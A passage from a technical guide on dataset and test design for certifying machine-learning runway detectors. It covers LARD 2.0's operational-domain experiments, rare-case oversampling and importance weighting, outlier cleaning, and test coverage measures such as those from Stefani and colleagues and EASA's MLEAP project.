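- roll, up to 30° either way beyond 4,500 m, 15° from there to 2,500 m, and 10° closer in

The cone's lateral range shrank from 4° in the first LARD to 3°, but its ranges for descent angle, pitch and yaw all grew. The paper describes the cone as tighter, which is true only of some parameters.

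LARD 2.0 also changed how positions are sampled. *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023) placed them around the centre of each range with Gaussian noise. LARD 2.0 draws them uniformly, so far more of them fall near the limits. If a range ends three standard deviations from its centre, for example, only about 0.4% of Gaussian draws within the range fall in the tenth farthest from the centre, compared with 10% of uniform draws.

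Ducoffe and colleagues used about 450 training images of each of 32 runways. They reasoned that thousands per runway would look too alike, while a few dozen would include too few edge cases. LARD 2.0 has fewer images of each runway but covers far more runways, about 980 at 260 airports. It draws 30 positions for each runway and renders them with five generators: Google Earth Studio, Bing Maps, ArcGIS, X-Plane and Flight Simulator. This should have produced nearly 150,000 images, but only about 110,000 passed quality control. Some discarded images had the camera inside a hillside, so approaches over high ground may be under-represented even though the positions were drawn uniformly. A developer should check coverage again after discarding images.

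#### The Extended ODD experiment

Many images show more than one runway, and the aircraft may be inside the approach cone of one but not another, so LARD 2.0 labels each runway separately. A runway is "In ODD" if every parameter is within its limits, and "Extended ODD" if at least one exceeds its limits but none goes beyond twice the limit. With a lateral limit of 3°, this band extends to 6°. The band also includes runways that fall slightly outside the limits because their positions differ by a few metres between generators.

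The experiment compares two detectors with the same design and settings. One had only In ODD runways as targets, and the other had Extended ODD runways as well. The test set contained 53,610 runways inside the ODD and 8,178 in the band, all at airports kept out of training. Because there is only one type of object to find, the mean average precision (mAP) in the table equals the average precision (AP).

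| Result | Trained on In ODD runways | Trained on In ODD and Extended ODD runways |
|---|---|---|
| mAP when only In ODD runways count as correct | 0.697 | 0.627 |
| mAP when the detector must find both kinds | 0.650 | 0.694 |
| Extended mAP (e-mAP) | 0.688 | 0.698 |
| Extended ODD runways found | 4,632 (57%) | 7,808 (95%) |
| All detections | 80,002 | 100,504 |

The fall from 0.697 to 0.627 comes at least partly from the scoring rather than from worse detection inside the ODD. If the second detector correctly outlines a runway in the band, the In ODD score counts that as a false alarm. The e-mAP avoids this by accepting whichever band runways give the detector its best score, and on that measure the second detector is slightly ahead. LARD 2.0 concludes that training on the band slightly reduces precision in the core of the ODD. The numbers do not establish this, because they do not separate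 band detections from real mistakes.

They do not rule it out either. The second detector produced 20,502 more detections but found only 3,176 more runways in the band. The paper does not explain the other extra detections. They may be low-confidence boxes, which have little effect on mAP, but a system that acted on all of them could have a problem.

Neither detector limits its detections to runways inside the ODD. The one trained only on In ODD runways still found 57% of those in the band, even though training had treated them as background. If the aircraft must not use a neighbouring runway, another part of the system has to estimate the aircraft's position relative to each detected runway and check it against the limits. With that check in place, training on the band is attractive because it makes the detector more reliable where a small measurement error could place a valid approach outside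 the limits. The band then becomes part of the model's ODD, and the developer has to test it like the rest.

This does not justify adding outliers in general, because the band is narrow and the runway in it is still visible and correctly labelled. All the images are also in clear daylight, so the experiment doesn't show whether a similar margin would help for visibility or sun height.

#### One generator or several

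In its second experiment, LARD 2.0 trained eleven detectors on different combinations of the five generators. The detector trained on all five had the best average score, while the one trained only on X-Plane did well on X-Plane images but poorly on images from the other generators. A developer who simulates every low-sun image in one program therefore risks teaching the model how that program draws low sun. Using several generators reduces the risk, but these tests used only synthetic images, so they do not show how well the detectors would work on a real approach.

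### Completeness against representativeness

A dataset is complete if it has enough images from every part of the ODD, including parts that the aircraft seldom enters, and representative if its proportions match those in operation. In the earlier example, low-probability sampling raised the number of images with a wet runway, low sun and worn markings from 2 to 3,000 per 100,000, which made the dataset far more useful for learning but no longer representative.

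EASA's data quality requirements include both properties. In *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026), the developer first compares the data with a target distribution to find under-represented regions, then checks coverage of the ODD. This order is sensible, but it does not specify what the target distribution for training should be. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) lists as an open question whether the training, validation or test set has to be representative.

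A developer can add rare cases to the training set and measure nominal performance on a separate set that keeps the proportions found in operation. The developer would then have to justify the training set's departure from those proportions, and an assessor may not accept it without evidence that nominal performance has not suffered.

### The loss with and without weights

Importance weights seem to offer a way to have both properties at once: oversample the rare conditions, then correct for it in the loss. Suppose the developer draws $n$ training images from the sampling distribution $q(x)$, while conditions in operation follow $p(x)$. Without weights, training minimises the average loss

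$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i) \;\approx\; \int q(x)\,\ell(x)\,dx$$

Here $f(x_i)$ is the model's output for image $i$, $y_i$ is the label, and $\ell(x)$ is the average loss under condition $x$. The result depends on $q$, so oversampled conditions count for more. With the weight $w(x) = p(x)/q(x)$ on each image, the loss becomes

$$L_w = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,\ell(f(x_i), y_i) \;\approx\; \int q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\ell(x)\,dx = \int p(x)\,\ell(x)\,dx$$

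The $q$ cancels, which removes the emphasis that oversampling added. In the runway example, the 3,000 rare images again count as only two. They still show more variety than two images would, but training penalizes errors on them almost no more than it would without oversampling.

Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, describe two compromises. Flattened weights raise each weight to a power $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Relative weights replace $p/q$ with

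$$\frac{p(x)}{(1-\lambda)\,q(x) + \lambda\,p(x)}$$

With flattened weights, $\lambda = 0$ means no weighting and $\lambda = 1$ means full weighting. For relative weights it is the other way round. The next table shows the rare combination's share of the total weight in the runway example.

| Weights in the loss | Share for wet runway, low sun and worn markings |
|---|---|
| None | 3% |
| Flattened, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.1% |
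| Relative, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.006% |
| Full | 0.002% |

Flattened weights keep some of the emphasis, in this case about 50 times the operational share, while relative weights keep hardly any. The main benefit of relative weights is that they limit the largest weights, here to 2, which helps keep a few heavily weighted images from dominating training. *Stratified Learning* (2021) notes that weighting can reduce bias but greatly increase variance, and that large weights make predictions unreliable.

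### Whether a deep network responds to the weights

The calculation shows what the loss rewards, but a deep network may learn much the same thing whatever the weights. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018), Byrd and Lipton trained networks to tell cats from dogs and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. The weights had a strong effect early on, but after enough training, the results for most ratios were indistinguishable from those without weights.

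Weighting some errors more heavily changes little when a large network can classify every training image correctly, because it has no errors left to trade against each other. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a formal account of this effect. Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameter values, restored some of the influence of the weights, but dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not. The effect of a weight therefore depends on the regularisation setting, which the developer probably chose for other reasons.

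Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, repeated the cat and dog experiment with similar results. Vo also trained networks on sets with up to 16 times as many images of one animal as of the other. The networks favoured the more common animal, and importance weights did not correct this. Another test varied the mix of animals within a broader "animal" class and found almost no benefit from weights. This result is less informative because every model scored about 50% on a choice between two classes, so none had learned anything useful.

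These are classification experiments. A runway detector also has to predict the position of a box, and it rarely matches every label exactly, so some errors remain for the weights to act on. A developer who uses weights should test their effect by training once with them and once without, and comparing the results separately for rare and nominal conditions.

### Choosing the share

A slight loss on nominal data can outweigh a large gain on rare data. Suppose extra training images cut the failure rate on the rare combination from 20% to 5%, but raise it on all other frames from 0.10% to 0.11%. About 20 in a million frames in operation contain the rare combination, so per million frames, failures on those 20 fall from about four to one, while failures on the rest rise from about 1,000 to 1,100.

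The rare combination still matters, because the model has to work throughout the ODD and a failure in glare may be harder for a pilot to notice. But the developer needs both a minimum score for each rare condition and a maximum loss on nominal data.

The simplest way to keep the emphasis moderate is to set it when composing the training set. For example, the developer can draw 80% of the images at operational frequencies and 20% from rare regions. No importance weight can then exceed 1.25, and the developer can leave weights out of the loss. To choose the percentage, they can train with several, as Rüter and colleagues did, and keep the smallest that meets the requirement for rare conditions. Each percentage needs several training runs, because a one-point change may be due to chance. The comparison should use validation data, so that the test set stays independent.

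Over-emphasis can show in several ways:

- **Nominal scores fall.** When Chigot and colleagues replaced half of the synthetic day images with night ones, the detector trained only on synthetic images dropped from 59.0 to 57.6 by day. The mixed sets, which kept all their real day images, did not drop.
- **More synthetic data stops helping.** With Class 2 images, the drone detector scored 0.29 above 70 m at the smallest amount and 0.24 to 0.25 at larger ones, below the 0.27 it reached without any.
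- **False alarms increase.** A detector trained on many runways with worn markings may start to accept taxiways or roads.
- **The model memorises the rare images.** It does well on repeated training images but poorly on the same condition at another airport. Repeating twelve images a hundred times still gives the model only twelve examples.

The developer should split the data by airport or approach before repeating any images. Otherwise, copies of a training image can end up in the validation set and hide overfitting to the repeated images.

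### What to record

*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) gives a good example of how to document oversampling. It states that the training set repeats clips of left and right turns five times, and gives the resulting mix: 23.3% right turns, 18.6% left turns, 21.4% stopping and 36.7% straight driving. A reader can work out from these figures that oversampling raised turns from about 13% of the set to 42%.

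For each edge-case condition in a runway data set, a developer should record:

- its estimated share in operation, with the source and uncertainty of the estimate
- its share in training, before and after any repetition
- the number of separate approaches and airports behind the images
- the method used to obtain them, including the simulator and its version
- the number of images discarded and why
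- any weights in the loss, with the formula and the value of $\lambda$
- results on rare and nominal data, with and without the extra images

*Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (2019) lists four properties a data set should have: relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy. It distinguishes balance, which concerns only the proportions within the set, from completeness, which is how well the set covers the intended domain. The record should make the same distinction. A set with equal numbers of dry and wet runways is balanced, but it is far from complete if every wet runway comes from the same airport.

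## Removing outliers from the training data without losing rare valid cases

Frames from outside the ODD end up in a training set when, for example, haze thickens during a recording flight or an aircraft joins the approach from too far to one side. The developer has to remove these frames without discarding rare valid ones, which can look just as unusual. The safest way is to judge every frame against the written limits of the ODD and use statistics only to choose which frames a person should look at.

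### Why outliers stay out of training

Kaakai and colleagues keep outliers, inliers and novelties out of training because a model that learns from them may respond in ways that conflict with its intended function.

The first difficulty is deciding how to label an outlier. Suppose the second runway detector, which has a visibility limit of 3 km, receives a training frame taken 2.4 km from the runway in visibility of 2.5 km. The runway is barely visible, and nobody has specified whether the annotator should label it. If the annotator outlines it, the model learns to report runways in haze, where it has no accuracy requirement. If the annotator marks the frame as empty, the model learns to ignore faint runways and may then miss a valid one at 3 km visibility.

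Outliers also take up labelling time and some of the model's capacity, though the effect on capacity may be small in a large network. They can also affect detection in service. If the training set contains fog, an out-of-distribution detector that compares new images with that set will treat fog as in-distribution and not flag it.

The main reason to train slightly beyond the limits is to make the model behave more steadily near them, and the Extended ODD experiment with LARD 2.0 supports this for position and angle. A developer who wants such a margin should write it into the model's ODD. For example, the constituent could accept visibility down to 3 km while the model's limit is 2.5 km. The hazy frame above would then need an outline and a stated accuracy, and would no longer be an outlier for the model. The cleaning should therefore use the model's limits, not those of the constituent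 that contains it.

### A procedure for cleaning the data

Werner et al. point out that EASA describes the ODD as a framework for selecting, collecting and preparing data but does not prescribe tools or methods. The following procedure is one way to do it:

1. Keep the raw archive unchanged and convert the units on a copy.
2. Check every frame against the ODD's limits and dependencies.
3. Flag improbable frames separately, without removing any.
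4. Have a person classify each flagged frame as an outlier, a rare valid case, an inlier or a novelty.
5. Record the decision, the reason, the reviewer and the version of the ODD.

The first step is to check the units, because every later check relies on them. EASA mentions timestamps, distances and temperatures, and notes that normalisation, which rescales the values, can wait until the developer has dealt with outliers. One common normalisation method maps the smallest value to 0 and the largest to 1. If a distance of 5,500 m is entered as 5,500 km, all the valid distances from 0.5 to 5.5 km fall in the lowest 0.1% of the scale. Distance would then have almost no effect on any later measure of how unusual a frame is.

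For the second runway detector, the main numerical part of the check in step 2 is

$$0.5 \le d \le 5.5,\quad d \le V,\quad V \ge 3,\quad |\varphi| \le 4^\circ,\quad s > 0^\circ,\quad (s \ge 5^\circ \ \text{or}\ \beta > 30^\circ)$$

where $d$ is the distance and $V$ the visibility, both in km, $\varphi$ is the lateral angle, $s$ is the sun's height and $\beta$ is the angle between the sun and the camera's line of sight. The runway surface, paint and dirt need similar conditions.

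The check should have three possible results: inside, outside and undetermined. Frames with a visibility rounded to 3 km are undetermined. If the script treats them all as outside, the developer loses every edge case at the visibility limit, but treating them all as inside lets some outliers into the training data. A reviewer can often tell from the image whether a frame is inside or outside by looking for landmarks at known distances.

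The reviewer's decision determines what happens to the frame:

| Decision | What the reviewer found | What to do with the frame |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier | The record is correct and breaks a limit | Move it to a separate store for testing |
| Rare valid case | The record is correct and inside every limit | Keep it and protect it from later filters |
| Inlier | The record is wrong | Correct it from the source and repeat the check, or remove it |
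| Novelty | The record is correct, but the ODD lacks a parameter that would exclude the frame | Hold it back and propose the missing parameter |

Frames from one approach usually share the same weather, sun and runway, so a reviewer can often classify a whole approach at once. The exceptions are frames where the distance or angle crosses a limit during the approach.

### Why a statistical filter removes the wrong frames

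A filter that automatically discards improbable frames would be much cheaper than a reviewer, but it would also remove valid data. For the runway detector, suppose that 100,000 frames, all inside the ODD, include a wet runway at an illustrative rate of 10%, a low sun ahead at 2% and worn markings at 1%, and that these conditions are independent. A filter that drops the least probable 0.1% would remove 100 of these frames.

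| Combination | Frames before | Frames removed |
|---|---|---|
| Wet, low sun ahead, markings worn | 2 | 2 |
| Dry, low sun ahead, markings worn | 18 | 18 |
| Wet, no low sun ahead, markings worn | 98 | 80 |
| Wet, low sun ahead, markings intact | 198 | 0 |
| At most one of the three conditions | 99,684 | 0 |

All 100 frames were valid. Removing them leaves 99.9% of the images, so the set's overall statistics barely change, but no remaining frame shows both a low sun and worn markings.

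If the dataset also contained 300 similar frames from a foggy morning, all outside the ODD, they would be more common as a group than any of the four combinations at the top of the table. A filter that removes the least probable groups first would remove all 316 valid frames with two or more of the rare conditions before any fog frame. Changing the threshold cannot fix this, because the filter ranks frames by frequency, which does not determine whether a frame is inside the ODD.

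Filters that check one parameter at a time can miss invalid combinations. A distance of 5.5 km and a visibility of 3 km are each ordinary, so a frame with both passes even though haze hides the runway. Dropping the frames with the highest training loss risks removing rare valid cases along with mislabeled ones, because glare on a wet runway can also cause high loss.

The filter can undo deliberate oversampling. If the developer scores each frame in the set from low-probability sampling by how often that kind of frame occurs in operation, dropping the lowest-scoring 3% removes all 3,000 frames with the three rare conditions.

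The same scores are useful for flagging, where a false alarm takes a reviewer a few minutes to check, but they will miss many inliers and novelties.

### Finding inliers and novelties

Kaakai and colleagues give an example of an inlier. A record at Mach 0.35 and 20,000 ft is well outside the take-off domain, but a scaling error changes the altitude to 2,000 ft, which puts the record inside the domain. A model trained on that record could learn to produce a control value suited to 20,000 ft when the aircraft is close to the ground. No range check will find the error, because 2,000 ft is a valid altitude.

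A second data source can help distinguish errors from rare valid cases. Kaakai and colleagues suggest comparing dissimilar inputs during operation, and the same idea works on stored data. For instance, a developer could compare the barometric altitude with the GPS altitude and investigate any large gap.

For the runway detector, the image can serve as the second source. The earlier frame, taken 2.5 nautical miles (4.6 km) out, has a recorded distance of 2.5 km. At that distance, the near end of a runway 45 m wide should span about 1.0°, but it spans only 0.56° in the image. The ratio is about 1.85, the number of kilometres in a nautical mile. If every frame from one recording system shows the same ratio, the developer has found a unit error and can correct the whole batch. The developer must measure the width on the image, because a label generated from the wrong distance would agree with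 the wrong record.

Timestamps should be checked in a similar way, since they determine the recorded height of the sun. At Lisbon's latitude, confusing local time with universal time by one hour can shift that height by nearly 12°. An outlier frame with the sun straight ahead and 3° above the horizon could then be recorded as ordinary, although long shadows in the image would reveal the error.

Novelties are harder because every recorded value is true. Suppose an airport closes a runway and paints large crosses on it. An approach in clear weather is within all the second detector's limits, yet the system should not guide an aircraft to that runway. The ODD has no parameter for whether the runway is open. The data can be checked against airport notices, but only someone who has thought of closures will do that.

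Developers therefore need ways to search for parameters that nobody has listed. One way is to find pairs of frames that have nearly identical parameter values but on which the model performs very differently, then look for what else differs between them. This would reveal the missing parameter in the air-temperature example from Kaakai and colleagues, because the same speed and altitude call for different responses in warm and cold air.

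Another method is to look for unexplained clusters. EASA suggests using principal component analysis, which reduces data with many dimensions to two or three that can be plotted, to spot gaps and clusters in a data set. If the developer applies it to image features and finds a separate cluster whose recorded parameters are all ordinary, a person should look at those images. They may share only an unusual camera setting, but that setting may also belong in the ODD.

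After the developer adds a parameter, the whole archive needs another check. Frames with painted crosses then become outliers, and the reviewer may find more outliers among frames that were never flagged.

### When recurring outliers change the domain

Recurring outliers can show that the ODD is wrong, as the cargo aircraft did in the take-off example. Kaakai and colleagues say the cause may be an error in the requirements, a deficiency in data collection or a lack of knowledge. The correction may affect the ODDs of both the model and the constituent.

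Suppose 60 approaches to one airport have lateral angles between 4° and 5°, beyond the runway detector's limit of 4°. The developer should first find out why. If the published approach is angled to avoid a hill, these flights are legitimate and the limit is probably too tight. If the crews had drifted off course and should have broken off the landing, the limit may be right however often this happens. People who know the operation have to decide which explanation applies, because counting the outliers can't settle it.

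The machine-learning team should not change the limit alone, because a wider ODD for the detector may expose other components to conditions they were not designed for. Under DA-08 and DA-09, EASA asks applicants to validate each derived requirement, determine its effects, and pass it to the system processes and the safety assessment. A derived requirement is one that arises during development and may not trace back to a higher-level requirement.

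If the team raises the limit to 5°, it has to reclassify the stored data:

- Frames between 4° and 5° move from the outlier store into the pool for training and testing, provided they meet the other limits.
- Those frames also leave the test set for out-of-domain inputs, where accepting them would otherwise count as a failure.
- Frames at exactly 4° lose their status as edge cases for lateral angle.
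- Frames at 5° become the new edge cases, and there may be very few of them.

The last change is easy to overlook. If the 60 approaches cluster around 4.5°, widening the ODD could leave almost no data near its new boundary until the developer collects or simulates more.

### Selecting data with a formal ODD

The check in step 2 is easy to automate for three or four parameters, but a full ODD is longer and is often written only in prose. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains* (2025) notes that existing standards are hard to use in automated test tools because they typically rely on natural language and lack a standard exchange mechanism. It proposes a formal specification that tools can exchange.

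*Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs* (Rabe, 2026) uses a formal ODD to select data. It represents the domain as a set of scenarios, each combining the vehicle's movement, the movement of surrounding vehicles or aircraft, and environmental conditions such as light of at least 500 lux. Logical constraints remove combinations that make no sense, such as a car crossing a motorway. A "support function" then links each scenario to the data points that show it.

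The developer first describes the ODD in words, then breaks it into dimensions such as weather and road type, turns these into formal scenarios, analyses the data set along the same dimensions, and finally removes unneeded data and fills gaps. The developer assesses whether the data cover the ODD, whether each scenario has enough data points, and whether their distribution represents the ODD without bias.

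Rabe claims a "substantial dataset reduction while preserving performance" in the abstract but gives no figures for either. The paper is a doctoral research plan that lists tests on the driving data sets KITTI, Cityscapes and nuScenes as future work, so the claim is still a hypothesis.

In the runway example, keeping at most 1,000 frames of each of the eight combinations would leave 4,198 of the 100,000 frames. This would cut the set by about 96% without removing any frame with two or more of the rare conditions. The statistical filter removed only 0.1% of the set but lost all the frames with a low sun and worn markings. However, the larger cut could also remove airports, backgrounds and surfaces that no parameter describes, and EASA notes that nobody can codify every possible background. A developer would need to train the model separately on the full and reduced sets and compare the results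 to find out what it had lost.

*DataS^3* (2025), a benchmark on choosing training data for a particular deployment, provides some indirect evidence for using domain knowledge to select data. It covers five application areas with four deployments each. Training on subsets that experts chose for a deployment gave better results than training on all the data, sometimes by a wide margin. Existing automatic selection methods did not perform well, and none was best across the different areas. However, the benchmark did not test a formal ODD.

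Selecting training data with a boundary learned from data calls for particular caution. The method of Christensen and colleagues limits wrongly excluded points only on average, so it could exclude every frame with a wet runway, low sun and worn markings and still stay well within a 10% limit. In 72 test configurations on synthetic data, supplying known outliers also caused the method to reject up to 5% of the valid test points it had previously accepted. Christensen and colleagues did not test the method with mislabelled outliers. A valid frame mislabelled as an outlier could make the method exclude similar valid frames too.

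Automatic matching is less risky when used to find gaps, because a mistake then leads to extra review or data collection rather than the loss of valid data. In *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023), an interview study, one participant said that sorting camera data by the ODD's descriptions can reveal what is missing. Another warned that some required data, such as images with animals, are hard to collect. *Specifying Operational Design Domain in Autonomous Driving for Comprehensive Data Evaluation* describes a semi-automated tool that uses AI models to refine an ODD's attributes and check whether driving data sets contain them. Such a tool can show that a data set contains no wet runways, but it may not detect that the ODD omits closed runways.

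### What an assessor should ask to see

An assessor should start with the number of frames in the raw archive and follow them through to the final training set. Every frame should be in that set, in another data set or in a store of removed data, with a reason. The assessor also needs:

- the version of the ODD behind the check, and the script that applied it
- the number of frames and separate approaches for each rare combination, before and after every filter
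- the frames that the check could not place, and how the reviewers settled them
- the corrections to inliers, with the original values
- the proposed changes to the ODD, including rejected ones, and who decided on them

The counts for each combination matter most, because removing only 0.1% of all frames can still remove every frame of one condition. The assessor can also give a sample of flagged frames to a second reviewer who has not seen the first reviewer's decisions. If the two often disagree about whether a frame is an outlier or a rare valid case, the ODD's wording is probably too vague.

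Reviewers also need to check a separate sample of unflagged frames. If a reviewer checks 300 of them, each from a different randomly chosen approach, and finds no errors, the error rate could still be as high as 1% at the 95% confidence level. That would allow about 1,000 inliers in a set of 100,000 frames. A more direct test is to plant errors in a copy of the archive, such as 50 distances in the wrong unit, and run the cleaning again. If the cleaning finds only 30 of the 50, the developer should assume that real unit errors have also survived.

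## Testing inside the domain, up to its limits

Tests inside the ODD have to show that the model works in every part of it, including the parts an aircraft seldom enters. There are five steps, and the order matters because a mistake in an early step undermines the later results:

1. Set aside an independent test set.
2. Check that it covers the ODD.
3. Report results separately for nominal data, edge cases, feasible corner cases and rare combinations.
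4. Test stability under small changes to the input.
5. Test robustness in adverse conditions inside the ODD.

For the second runway detector, the developer should reserve whole airports for the test set before training starts. Otherwise the model may do well because its training data included the same runway from a slightly different position. The people who train the model should not see the test results until they have chosen a final version, because each choice they make after seeing the results makes the test set less independent.

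### Dividing the domain into cells

The usual way to check coverage is to split each parameter's range into bands, which divides the ODD into a grid of cells, and count the cells that contain at least one test image. The number of cells grows very quickly as bands or parameters are added. The second runway detector has seven numerical parameters (distance, lateral angle, visibility, the sun's height, the sun's angle from the line of sight, paint and dirt) and a surface that is either dry or wet. With five bands for each numerical parameter, there are $5^7 \times 2 = 156{,}250$ cells, and a test set of 100,000 images could fill at most 64% of them. Ten bands would give 20 million cells. Five bands with descent angle, pitch, roll and yaw added would give about 98 million.

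Combinatorial coverage is a less demanding measure that counts how many combinations of values for any two or three parameters appear in the test set. The same eight parameters have only 595 pairs and 5,425 triples of values, some of which the ODD rules out. *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets* applies this measure to images by describing them with a model of the environment, and uses it to find missing data and generate test sets. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, used combinatorial coverage to select images of handwritten digits that stress a model.

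A full grid can still miss the edge cases. If visibility runs from 3 to 20 km in five equal bands, the lowest band ends at 6.4 km, and an image taken in 6 km of visibility fills the cell without testing the limit. The developer should therefore add a thin band at each limit, such as 3.0 to 3.2 km. The rule that distance cannot exceed visibility also sets a limit, which the developer can easily cover by treating visibility minus distance as an extra parameter with a thin band just above zero.

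### Reducing the number of cells

Stefani and colleagues propose a method for reducing the grid to a size that a developer can cover completely. It has five steps:

1. **Grouping.** The developer merges related parameters, such as the type and intensity of precipitation. A sensitivity analysis then checks that the merged parameter does not hide a difference that matters for safety.
2. **Dependency analysis.** The developer separates relationships that follow from physics from those that need statistical estimates.
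3. **Constraints.** The developer removes combinations that are impossible or not critical for safety. Removing combinations only because they are unlikely requires the certification authority's agreement.
4. **Bins.** The developer divides what remains into bands, with narrower ones where a parameter has more influence on safety. A category without a natural order, such as the type of runway surface, needs separate treatment.
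5. **Coverage testing.** The developer compares the cells with the existing tests and lists the empty ones, which become new test scenarios.

If $\mathcal{B}_{\text{reduced}}$ is the set of cells left after the constraints, the coverage ratio is

$$r_{\text{cov}} = \frac{|\mathcal{B}_{\text{reduced, covered}}|}{|\mathcal{B}_{\text{reduced}}|}$$

Coverage is sufficient only when this ratio is 1. When it is unclear whether a cell matters, the cell stays in.

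Stefani and colleagues tried the method on VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance system that advises a pilot to climb or descend. Its five inputs, with the number of bins for each in brackets, are the altitude difference between the two aircraft (100), the vertical speeds of the pilot's aircraft (32) and the other aircraft (32), the time to their closest approach (60) and the previous advice (9). The tests came from 1.97 million states recorded in earlier simulations.

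| Stage | Cells | Cells with at least one test |
|---|---|---|
| All five inputs | 55,296,000 | Not stated |
| Previous advice and the other aircraft's vertical speed reduced to one bin each | 192,000 | 6,455 (3.36%) |
| After the constraints | 76,416 | 2,001 (2.62%) |

Two constraints removed 60.2% of the 192,000 cells. The first, described earlier, excludes altitude differences too large to close in the time left. It has no effect when more than about 26 seconds remain, because the own aircraft can then close even the largest difference in the ODD. The second excludes encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically. A calculation from the published ranges suggests that the first constraint removes about 20% of the cells and the second removes half of the rest.

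The second rule is less safe than the first. It assumes that an aircraft that is below the other and descending will keep descending, but the network still gives advice in that situation, and wrongly advising a climb could create a conflict in an untested cell. The altitude rule avoids this because it allows for the fastest climb or descent in either direction.

The much larger cut, from 55 million cells to 192,000, depends on what the test is meant to show. The intruder always flies level in the simulations, so covering all 76,416 cells would provide no evidence about a climbing or descending intruder, although the listed ODD allows up to 3,200 ft per minute either way. Restoring the 32 bins for the intruder's vertical rate would bring the grid back to more than 6 million cells before any constraints are applied.

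The earlier simulations had a different purpose, so their low coverage is not a fault, but it shows that a large data set can still have low coverage. The 1.97 million states fell into only 6,455 cells, an average of about 305 per cell, and the constraints later removed 69% of those cells.

### What one test in a cell can show

A cell counts as covered after a single test, whatever the result. If a model fails on 20% of the inputs in a cell, one test has an 80% chance of missing the problem. Stefani and colleagues make this point with the software-testing principle that a test reveals a fault only if the test reaches the fault, the fault produces a wrong internal state, and the error carries through to the output. They regard coverage as necessary but not sufficient for safety.

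A covered cell provides even weaker evidence for a perception model than for VerticalCAS, whose numerical inputs within a cell differ by at most the width of the bins. Two runway images in the same cell can differ in the airport, the background, the tyre marks and many other properties that no parameter describes. Stefani and colleagues also warn that a network may represent similar inputs very differently, or different inputs similarly. Each cell that matters for safety therefore needs several images from different airports.

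There is no agreed number of images per cell. A NASA report lists coverage among the evidence for certifying machine-learning components but leaves open how much evidence is enough for a given level of criticality.

### Measuring coverage without a grid

Geometric measures use the shape of the data instead of a grid. Stefani and colleagues summarise a comparison of these measures from *Coverage-driven synthetic data generation for machine learning assurance* (Hirschle, Kirov and colleagues, 2024). A convex hull around the data has a clear boundary, but it does not show gaps inside that boundary and becomes hard to compute with many parameters. Another option is to place a sphere around each data point and measure the volume the spheres fill, but the result depends heavily on the chosen radius and can exceed 100%. Hirschle and colleagues prefer kernel density estimation, which scales better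 and identifies regions where data are sparse. This helps a test planner decide where to add images, but someone still has to choose the density at which a region counts as covered.

#### MLEAP's tests on images

The most direct evidence on coverage measures for images comes from MLEAP, a research project that Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out for EASA from 2022 to 2024. EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the project's final report, found almost no tools designed to measure completeness or representativeness. The project's conclusions are the consortium's and do not commit EASA.

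The consortium reviewed more than 80 methods and selected about 20 for testing. One application was a network that finds dents and lightning damage in photographs of aircraft. EASA (2024) published slides with the results, which include the following:

| Method | Result on the damage images | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | Augmentation made the plotted data denser but less spread out | Someone has to interpret the plot |
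| Entropy, a measure of how varied the pixel values are | Augmentation affected the types of damage very unevenly | A class may have high entropy only because it is harder |
| Cleanlab, an open-source suite of data-checking tools | 7.7% of the dent images for training were blurry and 3.9% were near-duplicates | Its model-based checks suit classification and need a mature model |
| Neuron coverage, which records which parts of the network respond | No visible difference between original and augmented data | Needs access to the network's internals |
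| Feature-space measures | No usable range for identifying boundary cases | Worked better for classifying handwritten digits |

In the slides, the denser plot is treated as a gain in completeness and the smaller spread as a loss of representativeness. By the project's own definitions, a smaller spread should count against completeness, so this result is hard to use. The neuron-coverage result is also ambiguous. The consortium concluded that the network had not learned from the augmented images, but the measure may not be sensitive enough to show what the network learned.

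A method that searches for missing combinations of categories would suit the runway detector's written parameters better. It finds the most general combination with too few examples. For example, if no images have both a low sun and worn markings, it reports that pair instead of listing the dry and wet versions separately. The consortium tested the method mainly on small demonstration data sets, and its results depend on how many examples count as enough.

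The executive summary of EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* concludes that no single method is sufficient and recommends using the ODD to specify the data in advance and the trained model to find remaining weaknesses. For edge and corner cases, the tester can generate images with or without access to the model's internals. This approach is sensible as long as the tester keeps images chosen because one model fails on them separate from those that establish coverage, since mixing them would gradually turn the test set into a record of that model's weaknesses.

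#### Why neuron coverage is a poor substitute

Engineers testing ordinary software often measure how much of the code their tests have run. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Cofer (2023) argues that the equivalent measure does not work for neural networks, because 100% is too easy to reach and a high score cannot reveal missing requirements or insufficient data. The University of Stuttgart likewise notes that neuron coverage does not show whether a network has been tested across its ODD, and has been developing an alternative since 2025. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, lists the link between structural coverage and the purpose of testing as an open problem.

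#### Proving a property for a whole cell

Formal methods can prove a property for every input in a region, which is a stronger result than a single test provides. ForMuLA, the 2023 project by EASA and Collins Aerospace, applied them to a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings from sensor data. EASA reports that the project demonstrated checks of stability, robustness and intended behaviour, but that the tools need further work before they can handle models with many inputs. The case study did not involve images.

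In a talk hosted by MathWorks, Collins Aerospace describes how such a proof can cover a whole domain. The developer divides the input space into regions and uses a solver to verify that the network's error stays below a threshold everywhere in each one. The method needs a small, bounded input space and a known function to compare the network with. A runway image has hundreds of thousands of pixels, and no formula gives the correct outline for every possible image.

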